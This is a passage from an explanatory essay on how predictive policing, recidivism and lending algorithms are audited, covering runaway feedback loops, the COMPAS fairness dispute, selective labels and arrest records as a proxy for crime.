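The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions that PredPol had made for a real police force. Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because surveys offer an independent measure of it. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which she thought more likely than dealing to happen near home.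 She added that the loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is true, but the loop does depend on the assumed 20%.

### Why patrols run away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with a mathematical model in which an urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. The share of black balls is therefore both the model's estimate of B's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to B.

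Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B then has 52.4% of the crime and should get 52.4% of the patrols. But if x is the share of patrols that go to B, its expected share of new records is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

If patrols start out evenly divided, B produces 52.4% of the records, which is correct. Once patrols follow those records, B gets 52.4% of the patrols and produces 54.8% of the next records. The formula counts B's higher crime rate again in every round, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually reaches 100%.

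The fit to the records improves as this happens:

| Model's estimate of B's share | B's share of new records | Gap between estimate and records | Gap between estimate and true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 54.8% | 2.4 points | 0 |
| 75% | 76.7% | 1.7 points | 22.6 points |
| 90% | 90.8% | 0.8 points | 37.6 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 47.6 points |

The correct estimate fits worst of all those in the table, and the estimate that leaves out A completely fits perfectly. If the two areas have equal crime rates, every estimate fits, because each area's share of the records equals its share of the patrols. The final split then depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

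Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's data. One area of Oakland had 609 recorded incidents and another had 379. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols based on estimated drug use, but its share in the simulation rose to 100%. The same happened when they paired the first area with one that had only seven recorded incidents, where the first area's correct share was 61.0%.

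Real police records also contain crimes that residents report, which do not depend as directly on where officers go. If these reports track the true crime rates and count for half of the data, the first area's share under the paper's formula is about 60% in the first pair and 66% in the second. In this model, residents' reports remove most, but not all, of the error.

The proposed correction is to discard records from each area in proportion to how often police go there. Suppose two areas have equal crime, and 90% of patrols go to the first. Officers might record 90 crimes there and 10 in the second area. Discarding 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's leaves nine in each. A department could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from areas police visit more often, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

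In the urn model, the correction recovers the true shares. Ensign and colleagues also tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. Uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs, while corrected ones stayed around the right ratio but were still very noisy. Because the correction changes only the input, a police department can apply it without access to the software's internal workings.

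The correction requires knowing how likely each area was to get a patrol, and it can't help with an area that police never visit. It also assumes that officers, once present, discover crime in proportion to how much there is. It removes the effect of where officers went, but leaves any label bias in what they recorded there, such as the unequal detection in the two-district example.

### Evidence from real patrols

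Both simulations describe an earlier generation of software that many police forces have since abandoned. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Oakland's council voted to ban predictive policing in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) said that similar forecasts are now often built into general police software.

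Field studies only partly support the simulated loop. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map of 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on some days, chosen at random, and a crime analyst picked them on the others, without officers knowing which. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but more crimes also occurred there, so arrests per reported crime did not rise.

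Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, but the trial's design has more important limits. It compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had the same biases. Because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same places, the trial could not show how months of algorithmic patrols would change the records. The algorithm also used data on burglaries and car crime, which police mostly learn about from victims. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for arrests or for crimes where officers have more discretion.

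Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found evidence that patrols can also lower recorded crime. In November 2019 a large US police department added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol forecast for it, which changed the boxes on the map that officers were told to patrol. PredPol kept computing the old boxes but stopped sending them out. Jabri could therefore compare the boxes officers received with similar boxes they never saw, after adjusting for each box's usual and recent crime. Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30% lower in the boxes officers received, and it did not seem to have moved to neighboring areas. Traffic incidents, which police mostly discover themselves, appear to have risen, though that evidence is weaker.

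For burglary and robbery, this contradicts the increase that Lum and Isaac assumed for drug crime. If patrols prevent burglaries, fewer burglaries enter the records and the algorithm will tend to send officers elsewhere. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime, but the size of the deterrent effect is uncertain. In a Philadelphia experiment described at the National Academies workshop, marked police cars reduced property crime by 31%, but that was three crimes in three months. Jabri also knew only where officers were told to go, not where they went. Treatment was unequal even though crime fell, since arrests for serious violent crime fell for white people but not for Black people.

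None of these studies followed a system through repeated retraining, so simulations remain the main evidence about where a feedback loop eventually leads. A recent one suggests the outcome varies by city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It found feedback loops both in predictive policing and in the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. Predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs it sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods.

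### Models that are stable without being right

The general theory of such loops is called **performative prediction**. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, summarise its main results. Write θ for a model and D(θ) for the data that arise when people use it. A model θ* is performatively stable if, for every other model θ,

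average loss of θ* on D(θ*) ≤ average loss of θ on D(θ*)

Loss measures prediction error. A developer who uses a stable model and retrains on the resulting data will get the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data do not change too much in response to the model, specifically if εβ/γ is less than 1. ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 at least halves the distance.

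A stable model can still be wrong. In the urn, sending every patrol to B is stable, because all the new records then come from B. A stable model may not have the lowest achievable loss, since another model might produce data that are easier to predict. And the loss compares predictions with the recorded outcome, Y, which may differ from the target.

The theorem also assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome, whereas a lender with selective labels sees repayment only from applicants it accepted. Valdrighi and colleagues use a small example to show how badly retraining can perform under selective labels. Suppose every applicant would repay. One in ten has the feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model has one parameter, θ, which lies between 0 and a maximum of, say, 5. It converts the score θ × x into a predicted chance of repayment. A score of 0 gives 50%, 5 gives 99.3% and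 −5 gives 0.7%. The lender accepts everyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%.

If the lender could see all the outcomes, it would choose θ = 0, because a higher value improves the predictions for one applicant in ten but worsens them for the other nine. At θ = 0 everyone has a 50% chance, so the lender accepts them all. But if it starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so the model fits their records best when θ is as high as possible, and a single retraining moves it to 5. The model now gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying, which fits the records almost perfectly. It gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance, although all of them would have repaid.

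The applicants' behaviour never changes in this example, so the missing outcomes cause the whole failure. The model is deliberately crude: even with complete data, it could do no better than give everyone a 50% chance. The example proves that retraining on accepted people can produce a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would select, but not that this usually happens to lenders' models.

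Valdrighi and colleagues propose that developers assume something close to the worst case for rejected applicants, within limits set by the repayment records of similar applicants who were accepted. In their lending simulation, complete data would produce a stable model, and this method came closer to it than retraining on accepted applicants alone. But the limits depend on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar people, which cannot be estimated from data on accepted applicants. The researchers estimated it by accepting a small group of simulated applicants at random.

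### Telling a loop from a good model

In both the urn and the lending example, accuracy would hold steady or even improve, which could mislead people who monitor deployed models, since they usually treat steady accuracy as good news. Some fairness checks can mislead in the same way. Equality of opportunity, a common standard, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of acceptance in each group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that a lender who calculates the gap between groups only from accepted applicants will always get zero, because everyone in the calculation has been accepted.

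To tell a feedback loop from a good model, a department needs to vary its patrols independently of the predictions. It could keep computing predictions for every area but withhold a random selection of them from its officers, much as PredPol did by accident in Jabri's study. If the model has found places with many burglaries, victims in the areas withheld from officers will still report many. If patrols produced the high counts, the counts in those areas will fall towards those of ordinary areas.

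This test does not work for offences that only police discover, such as drug possession, because an area without patrols will produce few records of them however common they are. For these offences, the department would have to send some patrols to places chosen at random, including places with low predictions, and compare the number of offences found per hour in high- and low-prediction areas. If officers find as many in both, the model's apparent accuracy came from where police had been patrolling. The comparison still assumes that an hour of patrol reveals the same share of offences everywhere.

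A fall in accuracy can be just as misleading. If patrols prevent nearly a third of the serious crime in the boxes they visit, as Jabri estimates, a model that correctly identified dangerous places will seem to have predicted too much crime. The withheld areas help here too, because they show how much crime occurs when police do not act on the prediction.

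## Audits of risk scores against recorded outcomes

In most evaluations of systems in use, an auditor collects the scores that a system gave to real people, looks up those people's later records, and checks how well the two agree, first overall and then for separate groups. These audits don't involve withholding predictions or sending patrols to random places. Some laws now require such audits, although the audits can't detect label bias in the records.

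For a long time, few people audited the risk tools used by courts. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the American news organisation ProPublica, cites a 2013 review of 19 such tools. The review found that only one or two American studies had examined the validity of most tools, and that the tools' own developers had often carried out those studies.

A tool can also look better than it is because of which figures auditors choose to publish. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out that many validation studies report the AUC but not how often a "high-risk" label is correct. The COMPAS score for violent crime ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 65% of the time, but only 20% of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime had one on their record two years later. Few defendants have a new arrest for violence, so even a fairly good ranking places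 many defendants without one above the cut-off.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016) reported that COMPAS risk scores were biased against Black defendants. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants.

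| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: medium or high scores among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low scores among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: new arrests among people with medium or high scores | 63% | 59% |

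ProPublica's case rested on the two error rates. Black defendants with no new offense on record were almost twice as likely as white defendants with none to have had a medium or high score. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that these statistics ignore the groups' different recidivism rates. It relies on the last row of the table, where the groups are close, and on their similar AUCs. Other critics of ProPublica argued that the proper standard was calibration, meaning that people with the same score should have the same rate of new arrests whatever their race, and COMPAS did well by that standard.

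Both sets of figures are correct. Suppose a tool rates people only as high or low, and in each of two groups 60% of those rated high and 30% of those rated low have a new arrest, so the tool is perfectly calibrated. If 600 of the 1,000 people in the first group are rated high, 520 people in that group will have no new arrest, and 240 of them (46%) will have been rated high. If only 300 of the 1,000 people in the second group are rated high, the same calculation gives 120 out of 610, or 20%.

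Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that the conflict is unavoidable, apart from special cases such as perfect prediction, whenever the groups' recorded rates differ. For yes-or-no predictions it follows from an identity, in which p is the share of a group with a new arrest, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value:

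FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If white defendants in ProPublica's data had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would be 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, because a smaller share of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. A developer can equalise some of these measures between the groups but not all of them.

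The two sides disagreed about which kind of equality a court should want, but both relied entirely on arrests to measure reoffending. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as predicting a new "offense", but the company's 2009 validation study counted arrests that led to a charge. ProPublica deliberately adopted the same benchmark. *Machine Bias* opens with an 18-year-old Black woman who received a high score after taking a child's bicycle and scooter. The text reports that she faced no new charges over the next two years, but a picture caption reads "She did not reoffend."

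*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, concludes that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. The claim about rearrest is roughly right for race but not for sex. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, as measured by arrests, compared with 48% of women. The claim about reoffending depends on how closely arrests track crime in each group, which the Broward County data cannot show.

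### An error that both sides missed

ProPublica's file also miscounted arrests for a reason unrelated to policing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the two-year file included people scored less than two years before the data ended. ProPublica had kept defendants if it could follow them for two years or if they had a new arrest within two years. People scored too late to be followed for two years could therefore enter the file only if they had a new arrest, and 998 did.

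Without the extra people who had new arrests, the share of defendants with a new arrest falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The positive predictive value falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra people had much the same scores as the others with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but Northpointe's preferred figures look worse, since about half of the medium and high scores went to people who had no new arrest.

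Northpointe reanalysed the same file without noticing the mistake, as did a group of academics in a separate rebuttal. Checking overall accuracy would not have revealed it, because accuracy is 65.4% with the extra people and 65.8% without them.

### How many hidden offences would change the result

Fogliato and colleagues measured how wrong the arrest records would have to be before conclusions like Northpointe's no longer held. They assumed that police never arrested an innocent person and that every Black defendant who reoffended had a new arrest on file, but that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested. They called these white defendants hidden recidivists and used α for their share of all white defendants.

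The assumption that police catch every Black reoffender is unrealistic, but it simplifies the calculation by making α stand for the extra offending that police miss among white defendants. The paper's supplement shows how to drop the assumption. A given α fixes how many white defendants to move from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", but not which ones. Fogliato and colleagues therefore compute the result for the most extreme choices, such as moving only those with the highest scores or only those with the lowest.

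The usual test of calibration is a regression that predicts rearrest from the score and the defendant's race. A score passes if race adds nothing significant, and COMPAS passes. But suppose that 4% of white defendants reoffended without being arrested, while police missed no Black reoffenders. COMPAS then fails for some choices of which white defendants were missed. At 7%, it fails whichever defendants they were. Since 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, the 7% figure means that police missed about 15% of white reoffenders. COMPAS would then underestimate the risk of reoffending for white defendants compared with Black defendants who have the same score.

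A second test compares the races at each of the ten scores separately, and even fewer hidden recidivists would overturn its result. Twenty, under 1% of the white defendants, are enough if they all had a score of 8, where the recorded difference between the races was already largest. If hidden recidivists can make up no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score, 30 are enough. These numbers are small partly because a result can change from "no significant difference" to a significant one without the difference being large. The twenty cases therefore show that the original result had little support, but they don't show that COMPAS is badly miscalibrated.

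Fogliato and colleagues also examined the popular view that COMPAS's unequal error rates result only from unequal arrest rates and would disappear if the groups offended equally. If α is 12%, meaning that 12% of white defendants reoffended but were not recorded as doing so, white and Black defendants reoffend at the same rate. Applied to ProPublica's table, the paper's formulas then give white defendants a false positive rate between 5% and 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, and a false negative rate between 37% and 60%, compared with 28%. Both gaps keep their direction whichever white defendants are the hidden recidivists, because the assumption doesn't change the scores, which were medium or high for 59% of Black defendants but only 35% of white defendants.

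The data support weaker conclusions about how well the tool ranks defendants. The AUC for white defendants is about 0.69 on the arrest records. With an α of 12%, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84, which would be very good for a tool of this kind.

The other dataset shows the opposite pattern. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006. At the same score, white offenders had fewer new arrests than Black offenders, so an auditor would conclude that the tool overestimates white offenders' risk and might recommend lowering their scores. Of the 31,607 white offenders in the data, 13,552 had a recorded reoffence. If another 1,001 reoffended without being recorded, and were spread suitably over the scores, the tool would be calibrated. Police would only have to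 miss 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended, again assuming that they missed no Black ones. Lowering white offenders' scores would then bias a tool that had been unbiased.

The extreme cases are unlikely. In the supplement, Fogliato and colleagues simulate ways the chance of getting caught might depend on risk, and the people who reoffend without getting caught are usually spread across the scores rather than bunched at one end. The ranges are wide because they rest on few assumptions.

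Stronger assumptions give narrower estimates, but the estimates depend heavily on the assumption chosen. Fogliato and colleagues used two standard methods to estimate, from the COMPAS arrest data alone, what share of white reoffenders police miss. Both methods assume that this share is the same whatever the reoffenders' features. One also assumes that some people are certain to reoffend, and its estimates ranged from 12% to 18%, depending on the model. The other assumes that people's features fully determine whether they will reoffend, and its estimate was about 55%.

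### Profits on loans

In lending, the record is often closer to the target, but auditors rarely see the information behind a lender's decisions. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had unusually good access for *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. A large American online platform gave them all the variables in its risk model, along with records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including every repayment, and of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. Software made every decision about approval and price.

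Comparing groups' default rates can be a misleading test for discrimination, even if the lender knows everyone's risk exactly. Suppose it lends to anyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If accepted applicants in one group have a 2% chance and those in another have an 8% chance, the second group will default about four times as often, although the lender applied the same rule to both. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

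Coots and colleagues compared profits instead. A lender charges riskier borrowers more interest. If it has judged the risks correctly, the extra interest should cover the extra defaults, and loans to each group should be about equally profitable. A group that yields unusually high profits is probably paying too much for its level of risk. For each group, the researchers totaled the money lent and repaid each month and calculated the annual rate of return.

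Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, and loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this test, the platform charged women too much, and Black borrowers and men too little, relative to how they repaid.

The lower profits on loans to Black borrowers and men do not seem to reflect a cautious lender accepting lower returns on safer loans. The platform's own profit targets for these groups were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. The gaps also do not seem to arise because these borrowers shopped around more and accepted only good offers. Coots and colleagues found the same gaps when they used the later applications to estimate what profits would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested.

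The most likely cause was miscalibration in the risk model. The platform would not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables, without race or gender. It underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. The platform's actual prices were consistent with this pattern, because at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

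Adding race and gender to the model corrected the miscalibration, though American lending law would not allow a lender to use them. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. The two models would have looked equivalent on a test of overall accuracy, but the researchers estimate that switching from one to the other would raise the average interest rate of Black borrowers by 0.8 percentage points and lower their approval rate by three points.

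These results cover only people who received loans, so the audit tests pricing but not approval. If a lender rejected Black applicants at random and priced its remaining loans fairly, the profit test would not detect the discrimination. Unrecorded impressions, like those a loan officer forms, matter less here because the software used only data that the researchers could also see. But the 125,345 applications don't show how rejected applicants would have repaid, and for profiles that the software always rejects, any estimate has to be extrapolated from people with other profiles.

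A smaller weakness of the audit is that its group labels are estimates. Lenders are not allowed to ask personal loan applicants about their race, so the platform estimated it from surnames and neighbourhoods, and gender from first names. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates can make racial gaps look smaller than they are.

The cause of the miscalibration is also uncertain. Coots and colleagues suggest that racial groups with similar incomes may differ in whether friends and relatives can help them when money is short. If so, including race would improve a model's predictions of default partly because race is a proxy for the wealth of applicants' friends and relatives.

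### Predicting the wrong thing

A score can also match its recorded outcome because it mostly captures some other characteristic. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this worry into a statistical test. Discriminant validity is the requirement that a measure should not track concepts it isn't meant to measure, one of the seven questions on Jacobs and Wallach's list. The auditor names a permitted outcome, such as rearrest, and an impermissible one, such as being under 25, and tests whether the score predicts the permitted outcome better. The steps are as follows:

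1. Set aside some of the data and use them to convert the score into a probability of each outcome. One conversion turns a COMPAS score into a chance of rearrest, and another turns it into a chance of being under 25. This is called Platt scaling.
2. For everyone in the remaining data, calculate how wrong each probability was. Coston mainly uses log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. A forecast of 90% costs 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.
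3. Subtract each person's loss on the permitted outcome from the loss on the impermissible one. A positive difference means that the score predicted the permitted outcome better for that person.
4. Rank the differences by size and test whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. This is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.
5. If there are several models or impermissible outcomes, demand stronger evidence from each test, using a rule called Holm's correction, so that a lucky pass does not become more likely.

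When there are several permitted outcomes, the auditor instead ranks the score's losses on all the outcomes for each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank worst. Passing this test is evidence that the score predicts the permitted outcomes better than the impermissible one, but failing it is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

COMPAS failed the test for both age and race. Its AUC was 0.702 for rearrest, 0.690 for being under 25 and 0.679 for being Black, so it predicts youth almost as well as it predicts rearrest. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the score did not predict rearrest better than it predicted the other attribute, was close to 1 for age. For race it was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 after Holm's correction. Coston calls the result for race tenuous, and the paper's appendix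 lists race as a pass, with a p-value near zero, so it would be unwise to rely on the failure for race.

The result for age is less decisive than it looks, because some outcomes are easy to predict without any information about individuals. If 93% of people have a characteristic, a forecast of 93% for everyone has an average log loss of about 0.25. If only half of them have it, the best constant forecast is 50%, with a log loss of 0.69. Platt scaling doesn't remove this difference, although Coston presents it as a safeguard against differences in base rates. It makes the probabilities fit each outcome's frequency, and a well-fitted forecast of a very common or very rare outcome has a low loss.

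The same problem is more extreme in Coston's other example, a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their test scores and undergraduate grades. The table compares the outcomes in both datasets. Coston's figures for COMPAS imply that about 21% of defendants were under 25.

| Outcome | Share of people | Log loss of a constant forecast | AUC of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students: first-year grades above the median | 50% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
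| Law students: white | 93% | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Law students: highest family income category | 8% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| COMPAS: new arrest | 45% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| COMPAS: under 25 | 21% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS: Black | 51% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The law school model can barely identify students from the richest families, with an AUC of 0.54. Yet it failed the test for family income with a p-value near 1, and its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases. A model that gave every student the same score would have produced much the same result, because about 92% of the students were outside the top income category.

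The law school result is better supported for race. Constant forecasts alone would make the average loss 0.44 lower for race than for first-year grades, and the difference in Coston's data was 0.50. The model also ranks students by race much better than by grades, as measured by AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is. But the test measures improvement poorly. Coston also tried a version of the model trained to conceal race, which cut the AUC for race from 0.89 to 0.64, and that version failed the test just as clearly.

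Base rates fully explain why the COMPAS scores had a lower average loss when predicting whether someone was under 25 than when predicting rearrest. The difference was 0.14, but constant forecasts would produce a larger one, about 0.17. The scores therefore improve on a constant forecast more for rearrest than for youth, and an auditor could avoid the problem by comparing those improvements instead of the raw losses. The near-equal AUCs for the two outcomes are still a reason for concern, although age does predict rearrest, so a score that uses it properly will partly sort people by age.

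Race is the fairer comparison in the COMPAS data because about half of the defendants were Black and nearly half were arrested again. Even if a larger sample turned the borderline result into a clear pass, showing that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts race, rearrest could still be a poor proxy for crime, as Coston stresses. In the example of two districts with unequal detection, a score based only on district would pass the test for age and sex if both districts had the same mix of people. It would predict arrests better than it predicted age or sex, but it would rank people by actual reoffending no better than chance.

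An auditor could add residence in a heavily policed district to the impermissible outcomes, and a score that predicts the district perfectly would then fail. This check can catch only influences that the auditor has thought of and has data on. Coston notes that the COMPAS data leave out defendants who stayed in detention, although courts use tools like COMPAS to decide whom to detain.

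## Arrest records compared with reported and surveyed crime

Researchers need a second source on the same conduct to check how closely arrests follow crime. That source can help even if it also misses many offences, as long as its gaps follow a different pattern from those in the arrest records.

Suppose that each reoffender in the two districts commits one crime against a resident, and that victims in both districts tell survey interviewers about 60% of these crimes. If 200 people reoffended in each district, the survey finds 120 crimes in each, although police made 100 arrests in A and only 50 in B. Police must then have detected a smaller share of reoffending in B. If 200 people reoffended in A but only 100 in B, the survey finds 120 crimes in A and 60 in B, the same two-to-one ratio as the arrests. The survey can therefore distinguish these two cases, which arrest data alone cannot. Researchers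 don't need to know the 60% figure, but they must assume that the share is the same in both districts. If people in B distrust interviewers as much as they distrust police, both sources will miss the same crimes.

### Other sources on the same conduct

In *Comparison of Self-Report and Official Data for Measuring Crime*, Thornberry and Krohn (2003) list three basic ways to measure crime on a large scale: official records, surveys of victims, and surveys that ask people about their own offending. Official records include both arrests and incidents that police write up without arresting anyone. Traffic offences can also be measured with telematics devices, which log a car's speed and position.

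| Source | What it adds to arrest records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Police incident reports, such as the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) | Crimes that police knew about but that led to no arrest | Crimes that nobody reported; police agencies that don't take part |
| Victim surveys, such as the National Crime Victimization Survey | Crimes that victims kept from the police | Murder and drug use; what the offender looked like in most property crimes |
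| Self-report surveys, such as the National Survey on Drug Use and Health | Drug use, drug selling and drunk driving that police never discovered | Offences that people hide from interviewers; people in prison |
| Telematics | Speeding that no officer saw | Cars without a device; almost every other offence |

*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) estimates that among typical young men stopped for speeding, 72% of white drivers received a citation instead of a warning, compared with 75% of Black drivers and 77% of Hispanic drivers. These figures cover only drivers who were stopped, so they cannot show who was speeding or which speeding drivers the officers ignored. Telematics could help fill this gap if vehicles' speed logs were matched to citations.

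### Violent crimes known to police

Some researchers distrust drug arrests but regard arrests for violence as a fair measure of violent crime. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp called arrests for violence "the most unbiased criterion" available. Fogliato and colleagues, who tested this view in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, describe three reasons for it. The racial make-up of violent offenders, as victims describe them, roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. Several studies found that when police know about a violent crime, they arrest Black offenders less often than white ones. Officers also have less discretion over arrests for violence than for minor offences.

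The researchers used about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states entered in NIBRS between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or white. NIBRS includes incidents that did not lead to an arrest, so the researchers could calculate the share that did.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, white offenders |
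|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

Police arrested a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders in every category. Arrest records for violent crime therefore seem, if anything, to understate violence by Black offenders relative to violence by white offenders.

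Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where the crimes happened. Nashville police were about twice as likely as Memphis police to make an arrest after a simple assault. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so the statewide figures show a large racial gap. Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. Across all 16 states, the average gap within a state was 6 percentage points for simple assault, less than half the overall gap.

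Arrest rates vary more by place than by race. The rate for simple assault ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont. Some of this variation may be an artefact, since a police agency that submits only incidents with an arrest will appear to solve nearly everything. Some may be real, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into minor violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. NIBRS has too little information on cooperation to tell these explanations apart.

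The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of arrest while holding the others fixed. Among otherwise similar robberies, the odds were about 27% higher if the offender was white. The difference was 3% or 4% for the two kinds of assault, and it was not statistically significant for rape and murder. Other characteristics mattered far more. For example, the odds of arrest for robbery were less than half as high when the offender was a stranger to the victim.

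Even in these estimates, the difference between white and Black offenders changed in size, and sometimes in direction, when the researchers refitted the model on different subsets of the incidents. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to face arrest when the victim was white, but the difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black. For assaults, however, a later paper by some of the same researchers found a large difference when the victim was Black and almost none when the victim was white. The effect of race on the chance of arrest for violence therefore can't be summarized in a single number.

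So arrests for violence do not seem to exaggerate Black offending on average, which is consistent with Skeem and Lowenkamp's view. But a tool that scores individuals needs more than a correct average for each race. A statewide tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would tend to underestimate the danger from people of either race in Memphis. It would also tend to underestimate the danger from people who commit sexual offences, because police make an arrest in about a quarter of the rapes they know about but in more than half of the aggravated assaults. Fogliato and colleagues recommend that developers correct for this or build separate tools for particular crimes, as some developers already have for violence between partners.

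The 16 states do not include California, Texas, New York or Florida. NIBRS also counts most Hispanic people as white, and police presumably arrested the wrong person in some cases.

### Crimes that victims did not report

Police heard about only two in five violent crimes in 2019, according to the victim survey. If victims report some offenders more readily than others, the comparison above could be misleading. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, therefore combined NIBRS with the survey, using a simple identity:

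arrests per crime = share of crimes reported × arrests per reported crime

Nobody can link the survey to the police files record by record, so the researchers first used the survey to estimate the chance that police would learn about a crime, given features such as the type of offence, any injury or weapon, and the age, sex and race of the people involved. They then applied that estimate to each incident in the police files. If a certain kind of robbery has a 50% chance of reaching the police, each such robbery in the files stands for two that took place.

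By this estimate, police learned of 48% of violent crimes by Black offenders and 44% of those by white offenders, a difference that was not statistically significant. They made arrests in 37% of the known crimes by Black offenders and 49% of those by white offenders. Multiplying the two shares gives about 17 arrests per 100 crimes by Black offenders and 21 per 100 by white offenders. In relative terms, the gap was largest for robbery, with 9 arrests per 100 crimes by Black offenders and 17 per 100 by white offenders. After the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, only the difference for robbery remained statistically significant.

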